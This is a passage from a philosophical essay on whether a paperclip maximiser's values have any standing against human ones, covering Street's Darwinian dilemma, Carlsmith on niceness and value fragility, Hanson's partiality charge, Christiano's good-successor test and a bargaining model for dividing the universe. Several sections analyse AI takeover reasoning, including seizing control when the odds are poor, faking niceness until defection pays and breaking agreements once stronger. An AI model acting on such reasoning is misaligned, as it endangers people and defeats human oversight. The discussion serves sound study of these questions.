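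A person's conviction is evidence for a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a careful inquirer is ten times as likely to conclude that paperclips matter if they do matter than if they don't. If the human's credence that paperclips matter is one in a million, meeting an inquirer who has concluded that they do should raise it to about one in 100,000. But the maximiser wants paperclips because of an error in its code. It would want them just as much if they were worthless, so its conviction shouldn't change her credence at all.

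That is fortunate, because the cancellation is delicate. If the maximiser's devotion were even 1 per cent more likely in a world where paperclips are good than in one where they are bad, the sum would again come to 10^19 lives. Anyone who refuses to give up humanity on such slight evidence probably has good reason to distrust the method of adding up, whatever they think of the maximiser.

Yudkowsky has a more basic reason to disregard the maximiser, since he thinks it doesn't disagree with humans about what is right. Some readers of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* objected that agents with different aims obviously disagree about what to maximise, and that in ordinary English any conflict can be called a disagreement. But whatever we call it, a conflict of aims isn't evidence about what is right, just as one team pulling left in a tug of war is no reason to think the rope belongs on the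 left.

Sally and Bob, by contrast, each think that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments, in Yudkowsky's account. If Bob learns that Sally has heard his arguments and still thinks abortion is right, he has some evidence that he has missed something. This holds even if there are no moral facts beyond human values, because Sally's mind is similar to his, so her reactions are evidence of what he would think on reflection. Yudkowsky extends this to any psychopath who, when fully informed, would choose to take a pill that made them care about other people.

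Likewise, if two copies of the same maximiser disagree about whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, each should take the other's opinion seriously. Humans and maximisers can each learn about their values from their own kind, but this gives neither kind a reason to consult the other.

A realist might think that the human and the maximiser are answering the same question, perhaps because each has to decide what to do. That would make the maximiser's conviction relevant, but not informative. A stopped clock also shows a time, but nobody should set their watch by it. To treat the maximiser as a peer, the human would have to think both that it is answering her question and that its answer responds to the truth.

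It would be more worrying if a thousand unrelated civilisations had started with different aims and all come to value paperclips, because a single slip in one machine's code couldn't explain that. But one participant in the online discussion warned that beliefs can converge for reasons other than truth, such as helping their holders survive. The warning also applies to humans, nearly all of whom agree that their children's lives are valuable and might have agreed on this whether or not it was true.

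### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turns this worry into an argument against realism. She first claims that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have died early or harmed their young, and so left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel some of the same motivations, such as wanting to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them. If people had evolved more like the social insects, they might care about their own survival only as far as it helped the community.

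Street accepts that people reflect on these tendencies and sometimes reject them. But she thinks that if the basic tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgements would have been too.

A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. Street considers both possible answers:

1. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed people's values about without regard to the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by extraordinary luck, so most human values are probably mistaken.
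2. If there is a relation, evolution must have favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account. It is a scientific hypothesis, and she argues that a better one is available.

The better hypothesis, which she calls the adaptive link account, is that valuing things helped people's ancestors by making them behave in useful ways. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants as a result. This explanation works whether or not the belief was true. It is unclear how detecting an independent moral truth would have helped anyone survive, since failing to notice such a truth would not expose them to physical danger, as failing to notice a predator would.

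The adaptive link account also explains more, including why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many of them now reject. The tracking account can't explain this tendency as recognition of a moral truth unless outsiders really do matter less. Its only explanation for why people don't believe that purple things deserve to be screamed at is that the belief is false, whereas the adaptive link account can add that screaming at them would have wasted energy.

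Street argues that people can only test their values against other values of theirs. If evolution distorted all of them, reflection compares one set of distorted judgements with another, so a realist can't rely on it to correct the distortion.

Anti-realists avoid the dilemma by using people's attitudes to explain what is valuable, instead of the reverse. In Street's view, evolution and other causes gave people their attitudes, and what is valuable depends on which of those attitudes survive scrutiny in light of the others. It is then no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that people think they are. People can still make mistakes, for instance by favouring their own group when this conflicts with their other values.

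Street would also count Yudkowsky's account of "right" as anti-realist, because it implies that two communities with different attitudes are only talking past each other. He can therefore accept everything she says about evolution.

### Replies to the dilemma

Some realists defend the tracking account. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. If he is right, human values have a respectable origin that the maximiser's values lack.

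Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can safely accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. He concludes that evolution gives them nothing new to worry about. This may reassure a realist who is already confident that the claim is true. But the doubting human wants to know whether it is true, and she would need to settle that before she could tell whether evolution had misled her.

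The class notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describe a common response to Street's argument, which is that it goes too far because it would also refute realism about reasons for belief. The claim that people's reasons depend on their attitudes is much stranger when applied to what they should believe than to what they should do. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to beliefs, so she wouldn't regard this as a refutation. But the response does suggest that a human who distrusts her values because they evolved should ask whether she can still trust the reasoning that led her to distrust them.

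Pain looks like the best case for the realist, since it is hard to believe that evolution has tricked people into thinking that pain is bad. Street's answer depends on what "pain" means. It could mean just a certain kind of sensation. For this case, she imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy that sensation. The sensation no longer seems bad for him, though he should still let the leg heal. If "pain" instead means a sensation that the person takes to be bad, its badness depends on an attitude.

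Parfit might accept the second option, since he defined agony as having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. A realist can say that pain is bad partly because people dislike it, and that everyone has a reason to prevent it whether or not they care about the sufferer. The maximiser would have to be missing this last point. But evolution can explain why people believe it without assuming that it is true, because people who cared about the suffering of their relatives and allies would have had more descendants.

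### Evolution and the programmer's slip

Street notes that her argument doesn't depend on evolution. It applies to any cause that influences an agent's values extensively enough, provided the best explanation of that influence doesn't mention independent truths about value. The programmer's mistake meets both conditions. It determined the maximiser's only final goal, and nobody would suggest that it happened because paperclips matter.

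If evolution didn't track the truth either, then for a realist both the human's values and the maximiser's could be correct only by luck. The human does have more chances to be lucky, because it has more values. Suppose that each value an agent holds has an independent 1 per cent chance of being correct. A human with 50 values has about a 40 per cent chance of being right about at least one of them, while the maximiser has a 1 per cent chance of being right about its only one. But a human who is right about one value will probably be wrong about most of the other 49, whereas a maximiser that is right is completely right. On average, each agent gets 1 per cent of its values correct.

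Evolution is a better source of values than a slip if human values are at least roughly correct. The maximiser's makers presumably wanted something that people would recognise as good, and the slip kept them from getting it. If human values are badly wrong, the slip did no harm and might even have been an improvement, as it was for the warlord's prisoners. So anyone who ranks evolution above the slip has already taken a view on whether human values are correct.

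Worley assumes something similar when he discusses how to build AI without knowing whether moral facts exist. He recommends that designers make no assumption either way. He suggests that designers who wrongly assumed there are no moral facts might not lose much, because the facts would have influenced human values, and a machine that learned those values could pick up the facts indirectly. This is true only if some form of tracking account is correct, and Street argues that none is.

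An anti-realist like Street has no reason to rank one origin above the other, because she thinks an agent's attitudes count however it came to have them. A mother's love for her child is no less authoritative for having helped her ancestors to reproduce, and the same reasoning applies to the maximiser's devotion to paperclips, which started with a typing error.

A human who finds Street's argument convincing but remains a realist should become much less sure that flourishing matters. She still has no more reason than before to favour paperclips, because the confidence she loses has to be shared among all the other things that might matter, including helium, staples and the absence of paperclips.

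## Dividing resources between agents with different values

The human and the paperclip maximiser also differ in how they treat an agent that wants something else. People can value being tolerant, dividing things fairly and leaving their neighbours alone as ends in themselves, whereas a maximiser can't, because paperclips are its only terminal value.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that people who worry about AI often overlook this. They picture both agents as wanting to fill the universe with a favourite kind of stuff and disagreeing only about which kind.

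### The maximiser and the total utilitarian

The picture does fit total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future is the one with the most happiness minus suffering. Given enough power, someone who cared about nothing else would take existing people apart and use their atoms for hedonium, just as the maximiser would use them for paperclips. Moral rules with exceptions for high stakes don't avoid the problem. If someone may kill an innocent person only to save a thousand others, a galaxy of hedonium easily passes that threshold.

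Carlsmith hopes that most people, even very powerful ones, wouldn't behave like this. He cites an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer owned by extremely slow-moving aliens, whose society includes something like factory farming. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman is presumably nice, and so wouldn't slaughter all the aliens while escaping.

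Being nice, in Carlsmith's sense, includes giving some weight to what other agents want just because they want it. If aliens want to stay alive, that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. He doesn't think a nice agent should add up everyone's preferences and have none of its own. An agent that did this would help a sadist whose wishes were strong enough, and would make paperclips if enough maximisers wanted them.

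### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith then imagines a group of people who are kind and law-abiding but spend their spare money making paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He calls the desire to put their backyards to better use a "meddling preference", a preference about what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

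Carlsmith next supposes that the group grows richer and more numerous by honest means until it controls most of the future's resources. It never harms anyone and leaves everyone else plenty of space, but turns nearly all the galaxies within reach into paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste. He still thinks it is very different from a maximiser killing everyone for their atoms, because losing a race to settle empty land differs from being invaded. People may defend themselves against an invader in ways they may not against a competitor. For example, someone may kill five people who break in to murder them if that is the only way to survive, but may not run over five people on the road to reach a hospital in time to save their own life.

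On this view, people have two separate complaints against the maximiser: it kills and steals, and it wastes the universe. The maximiser could make exactly the same complaint about people only in the case of waste, because a nice human might switch it off in self-defence, but not merely because it wanted paperclips.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that we can learn much about maximisers from the neighbours. People who loved paperclips would still have friends, favourite brands and rival schools of thought, and their descendants would probably lose interest. If we tolerate them for these reasons, we have less reason to tolerate an agent that lacks these traits. Another commenter asked how consensual the group's trades could have been if everyone could foresee the result and other groups rejected it.

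### Whether niceness is just another human value

Yudkowsky had already noted that concern for other minds is itself a human preference. AI researchers often dislike talk of building machines that share "our values", because they want future minds to develop in their own way. But a powerful optimiser needn't share that wish. He gives the example of natural selection, which does nothing for old elephants that starve to death. He argues that most randomly chosen goals lead to sterile and repetitive futures, so someone who handed the universe to just any AI out of respect for diversity would probably end up with no diversity.

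One objection to favouring humans because they are nicer than a maximiser is that niceness may be a human value. Humans would then be better only by a human standard, and the maximiser could reply that humans are less devoted to paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that his liberal ethic is not a "neutral arbiter".

The best reply is that niceness, unlike a taste for towns, gives the other agent something it wants. Suppose a human in charge would set aside 1 per cent of the universe for paperclips, while a maximiser in charge would set aside nothing for people. The human's universe would then have some worth by both agents' standards, while the maximiser's would have worth only by its own. Both agents can check this, so they can no longer make the same accusation against each other. Each would also do better, by its own standard, if the other were nice.

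The reply establishes a structural difference that matters to both sides, but it would justify favouring the human only if a universe deserves more weight for having some worth by both standards. The maximiser has no reason to agree to that, since it would get 1 per cent of the universe instead of all of it. It would like humans to be nice only because it could take advantage of them. Another problem with the test is that an agent whose only wish is to satisfy others would do even better on it than an ordinary nice human, and would be just as willing to satisfy a sadist as anyone else.

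Carlsmith adds that niceness has practical benefits. Tolerant societies attract talented people. For example, many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the Manhattan Project instead of for the Nazis. A maximiser could appreciate these benefits, but it could respond by imitating niceness. A commenter pointed out that a ruthless agent can also maintain a good reputation until it can get away with abandoning it.

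### Value fragility

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing one ingredient could lose nearly all its worth. For example, people who never got bored might replay a single excellent experience forever, and a future without consciousness would have nobody in it to enjoy anything.

Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that, for any two agents A and B whose idealised values differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for A's values will by default be worth very little by B's. Either agent can be A, so if a slightly different agent's ideal world would be poor by human standards, ours would be poor by that agent's standards too.

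The usual argument is that similar values agree about the options people normally face, but favour very different outcomes when an agent searches a much larger range for the best option. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. Further on, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarians would eventually fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers would spend all their time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

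An AI that expects a universe run by humans to be almost worthless has more to gain by seizing control, even if it is unlikely to succeed. An AI that could get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small share of the universe would have much less reason to take the risk, provided it expected people to give it that share.

Fragility doesn't always apply, and when it does, it may apply in only one direction. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a maximiser's universe, but the maximiser would consider a universe with one paperclip very bad. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could be content with a universe of paperclips, or of rocks. Fragility can also be one-sided if only one of the agents is nice. Carlsmith wants a more rigorous case for fragility as a general claim, and he suspects that many people's ideal futures would be pretty great by his standards.

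### Other people as paperclip maximisers

The argument for fragility includes no threshold for how much two agents' values must differ before it applies. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply between humans. Yudkowsky thinks a future of people in experience machines, cut off from reality, would lose nearly everything of value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. If they would still welcome it on reflection, they are paperclip maximisers relative to Yudkowsky. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure might find each other's hedonium worthless. Egoists' values differ in an even simpler way, since each wants good things for a different person.

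The same reasoning could make people distrust their own future selves. Reading a book or falling in love might change someone's values a little, so the only safe ruler of the universe would be that person as they are now. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do far better than a maximiser. But anyone who uses the fragility argument against AIs has to explain why it doesn't also apply to other people. Perhaps humans would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith notes that this hypothesis is convenient and that nobody has yet defended it.

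A commenter objected that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet few people think they would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, although each of them would have a larger share of the power. This is a good reply to the claim that any difference in values is dangerous. It is less relevant to a paperclip maximiser, because most people who join the population don't want to turn the others into paperclips.

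If fragility holds between humans, "the human" in the comparison with the maximiser can't stand for everyone. People have never had a common utility function, and Carlsmith observes that they live together partly because laws, rivals and checks on power keep any one of them from taking over. He suggests that the danger from AI is partly a balance-of-power problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly treats the alignment of AI with human values as a special case of coordination among agents with different goals and information, and points out that the usual description of the problem doesn't specify whose values matter.

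For a balance of power to leave room for people, somebody who cares about people has to hold some of the power. A stable truce between maximisers of staples, thumbtacks and paperclips could leave people no room at all.

### Hanson's charge of partiality

The economist Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky about payoff tables, thinks fear of AI is often a kind of prejudice. In his 2023 Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he calls this prejudice "othering", which means singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because its members seem dangerously different.

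*AI Risk Convo Synthesis* draws on Hanson's recorded conversations with more than a dozen people. He says the best single explanation for their differences of opinion about AI risk is how partial they feel towards humans. He argues that our human descendants will also have strange values, be more capable than us, and displace us from power, perhaps violently. Yet people who worry about AI want to control its values far more tightly than they would accept for most humans. He suspects that they are overextending an evolved loyalty to their own faction, and says philosophers have good reason to distrust intuitions that favour one's own group.

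*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, another of Carlsmith's essays, sets out the charge in steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to create a nearly worthless future.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do either.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality.

The second step is the controversial one, and it is false of a paperclip maximiser, which would kill people for their atoms. Hanson could still say that calling its future worthless is partial, since only humans and similar agents would judge it that way. But he is mainly defending machines that are much more like us than a maximiser is. He expects early AIs to share many human values, habits and styles of thought, because people will build them to fill human roles.

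As evidence of partiality, Hanson notes that people who worry about AI tend to hold several views together. They expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, to change faster and to have experiences that matter less. Someone with good evidence that AIs were dangerous might also hold several of these views. But such evidence less obviously supports the view that AIs' experiences matter less, so his suspicion seems fairer on that point.

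Carlsmith recommends imagining conscious humans with equally different values in place of the AIs. If the conflict then seems less serious, the fear was probably at least partly about what the AIs are rather than about their values.

### Whether paperclips are a loaded example

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay complained that the choice of paperclips makes alien values look worthless from the start, because paperclips are dull. An agent devoted to strange music might create things people could see some beauty in, much as someone who dislikes death metal can admire the musicianship. The commenter would even find a paperclip maximiser interesting if each paperclip were unique and represented some moment or idea in its life.

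The complaint is strongest against predictions about real machines. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people picture a paperclip maximiser or something equally alien, and so expect little value from futures run by AIs, and cites a Twitter poll in support. Carlsmith himself calls the paperclip goal an "unfortunate cartoon".

Paperclips are a useful example for asking whether the two agents' values differ in any principled way, because they are so dull that the agents have almost nothing in common. Humans would willingly give a music maximiser a larger share of the universe, but because they like music. An agent that shares some of our tastes is easier to live with, but that doesn't show that its values have more authority than those of an agent that shares none.

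### Letting another mind take over

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which unaligned AIs, those that don't aim at what people want, would still be good successors to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than that. By most human standards, a paperclip maximiser would be worth far less.

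Christiano warns against assuming that AIs will be like our children. He says comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and nobody should assume that an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe would be good. Developers may also build machines that are very good at seeming sympathetic.

He still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, partly because of the golden rule. If aliens might be in our position, we could treat them as we would want them to treat us. He illustrates this with a scheme that he admits is crazy:

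1. A civilisation that can't safely build an aligned AI simulates a planet until intelligent life evolves there.
2. It tests whether the simulated beings would themselves hand over control in this way instead of risking extinction.
3. If they would, it shows them the real world and lets them take charge.

If every nice civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange homes, and each would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Ruthless civilisations would fail the test and gain nothing, although Christiano concedes that some might appear nice and then break the arrangement.

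The scheme selects successors for how they treat others, so beings with very unfamiliar tastes could pass. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) also separates acting morally from sharing our values, since even a machine that was a genuine moral agent might have different values from ours. But the preference for nice successors is Christiano's own, and a maximiser setting the test would look for beings that liked paperclips. He would also rather build an aligned AI if possible, because people could then take more time to decide before doing anything irreversible.

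### If the maximiser is conscious

Yudkowsky stipulated that the maximiser in the game over substance S feels nothing. If it is conscious, it may be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. People would then have a reason not to hurt it needlessly, and perhaps to help it when they would give up little by doing so. They could no longer favour their own side on the ground that only humans have feelings.

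If a paperclip maximiser were conscious, that wouldn't make its goal any better. Christiano distinguishes an AI whose welfare matters from one whose preferences would lead to a good future, and he worries that compassionate people will confuse the two. Similarly, most people think a prisoner's health matters without wanting his plans to succeed.

Improving an agent's welfare and satisfying its preferences can also require different things. Suppose that the maximiser is miserable whenever its factory stops. Someone who cared only about its welfare could make it content with just a computer, by connecting it to a simulation in which the paperclips keep piling up. Satisfying its preferences would require making real paperclips, since those are what it wants.

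Carlsmith notes that even if a paperclip maximiser that controlled the universe were conscious, the universe might contain little consciousness, because the paperclips would feel nothing. It could even contain a great deal of suffering. Some researchers worry that an AI indifferent to suffering might build worker machines that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them.

Carlsmith is open to tolerating sophisticated agents that aren't conscious at all. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness can support the moral importance people give it, and he imagines aliens who dismiss humans because human minds lack some feature their own concept requires. He thinks we should err on the side of including too many agents. This approach needs a criterion other than consciousness, and he admits that his own suggestions, such as cognitive sophistication, are vague.

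A conscious maximiser would also be harder to control ethically. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult both to keep humanity safe from them and to avoid mistreating them. Confining a dangerous maximiser, reading its thoughts and rewriting its goal would be sensible precautions, but people usually consider it seriously wrong to do such things to a person.

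*Against Coercion* (2026) considers the possibility that objective moral truths exist and that an AI could discover and adopt them. Such an AI might disagree with people mainly where their values were mistaken. One likely mistake is in how people treat AIs, so they would have to reconsider the moral status of artificial agents. This argument again assumes that an AI that knows a moral truth will act on it.

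Moral status might also give the maximiser a claim to a share of the future. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered programmers who could make an AI carry out their own idealised values, and argued that they should include everyone else's too, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith thinks that if these reasons apply to all humans, they plausibly also apply to AIs that are moral patients and already share the world with us. Wei Dai replied that humanity should keep control for now, because it might later discover which moral theory is right and regret giving so much away. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could use the same argument to exclude everyone but themselves.

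Dai then argued that the cases differ because programmers who kept all the power would provoke conflict, and because small groups have a poor record in moral philosophy, whereas humanity as a whole has made progress. These are reasonable grounds for including all humans, but they justify excluding AIs only while AIs have little power and no comparable record.

Another problem with dividing the universe equally among moral patients is that an AI can copy itself. One maximiser among 8 billion people would get about one eight-billionth of the universe. If it made enough copies to match the human population, the maximisers would get half.

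### A bargain

The two sides could also divide the universe by negotiation, which doesn't require the maximiser to be conscious or either side to be nice. Suppose humanity acts as one agent and gets a share s of everything within reach. Its utility is the square root of s, because each extra galaxy matters less to people than the one before. The maximiser's utility is its own share, 1 − s. If they don't agree, they fight, and each side has an even chance of winning everything. The fight uses up no resources.

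For humanity, fighting has an expected utility of 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. Humanity prefers a deal if its share s gives √s > 0.5, so s must be above 25 per cent. The maximiser also expects 0.5 from fighting, so it prefers a deal if 1 − s > 0.5, or s below 50 per cent. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives humanity between 25 and 50 per cent over fighting.

If humanity's chance of winning is p, the same calculation gives a range from p² to p. Carlsmith cites Toby Ord's estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which gives an idea of how much there is to divide.

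| Humanity's chance of winning | Human shares that both sides prefer to fighting | Number of galaxies for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 50% | 5 billion to 10 billion |
| 10% | 1% to 10% | 200 million to 2 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% to 1% | 2 million to 200 million |

At the low end of the range in the last row, humanity still gets 2 million galaxies. At the high end, its utility is √0.01 = 0.1, ten times its expected utility from fighting.

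Humanity and the maximiser can both gain from a deal because humanity prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average, while the maximiser cares only about the average. If humanity's utility were also equal to its share, it would reject any share below p, its chance of winning a fight, and the maximiser would refuse to give it more than p. No deal would then be better for both than a fight that destroyed nothing. Destructive fights make bargains easier. If fighting destroyed a tenth of everything and humanity had a 1 per cent chance of winning, the maximiser would expect 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 of the total from a fight, and would concede up to 10.9 per cent to avoid one.

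Niceness weakens humanity's bargaining position. Suppose humanity also gains utility equal to 0.1 times the maximiser's share, because it cares a little about what the maximiser wants. Its expected utility from an even fight rises to 0.55, but it now also gains something from any share it gives up, so the smallest share it would accept falls from 25 to about 22 per cent. The maximiser makes no such concession, so it would rather bargain with a nice opponent.

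The two sides still have to choose a point within the range. A standard proposal, by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. This gives humanity about 37 per cent of the resources when each side is equally likely to win a fight, and about 0.37 per cent when humanity's chance of winning is 1 per cent. Multiplying either side's utilities by a constant doesn't change the answer, so nobody has to decide how many paperclips a life is worth. But the result depends on how strong each side is and how it values extra resources and, as in the game over substance S, not on whether its aims are good or bad.

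The agreement also has to last. A maximiser that later became much stronger would break it if doing so led to more paperclips. Carl Shulman, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggested that two AIs could openly build a third whose goal was to carry out their deal, and then take turns handing it their resources in small amounts. Humans could try this with a maximiser only if they understood the third AI well enough to trust it.

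Another commenter proposed ignoring threats. Each agent would get the influence it would have had if nobody had gained any through murder or other abuse, so the maximiser would get some paperclips, but fewer than it could make by killing everyone. A nice human might offer this even to a helpless maximiser. A maximiser that could win a fight would have no reason to accept a smaller share than it expected to get by fighting.
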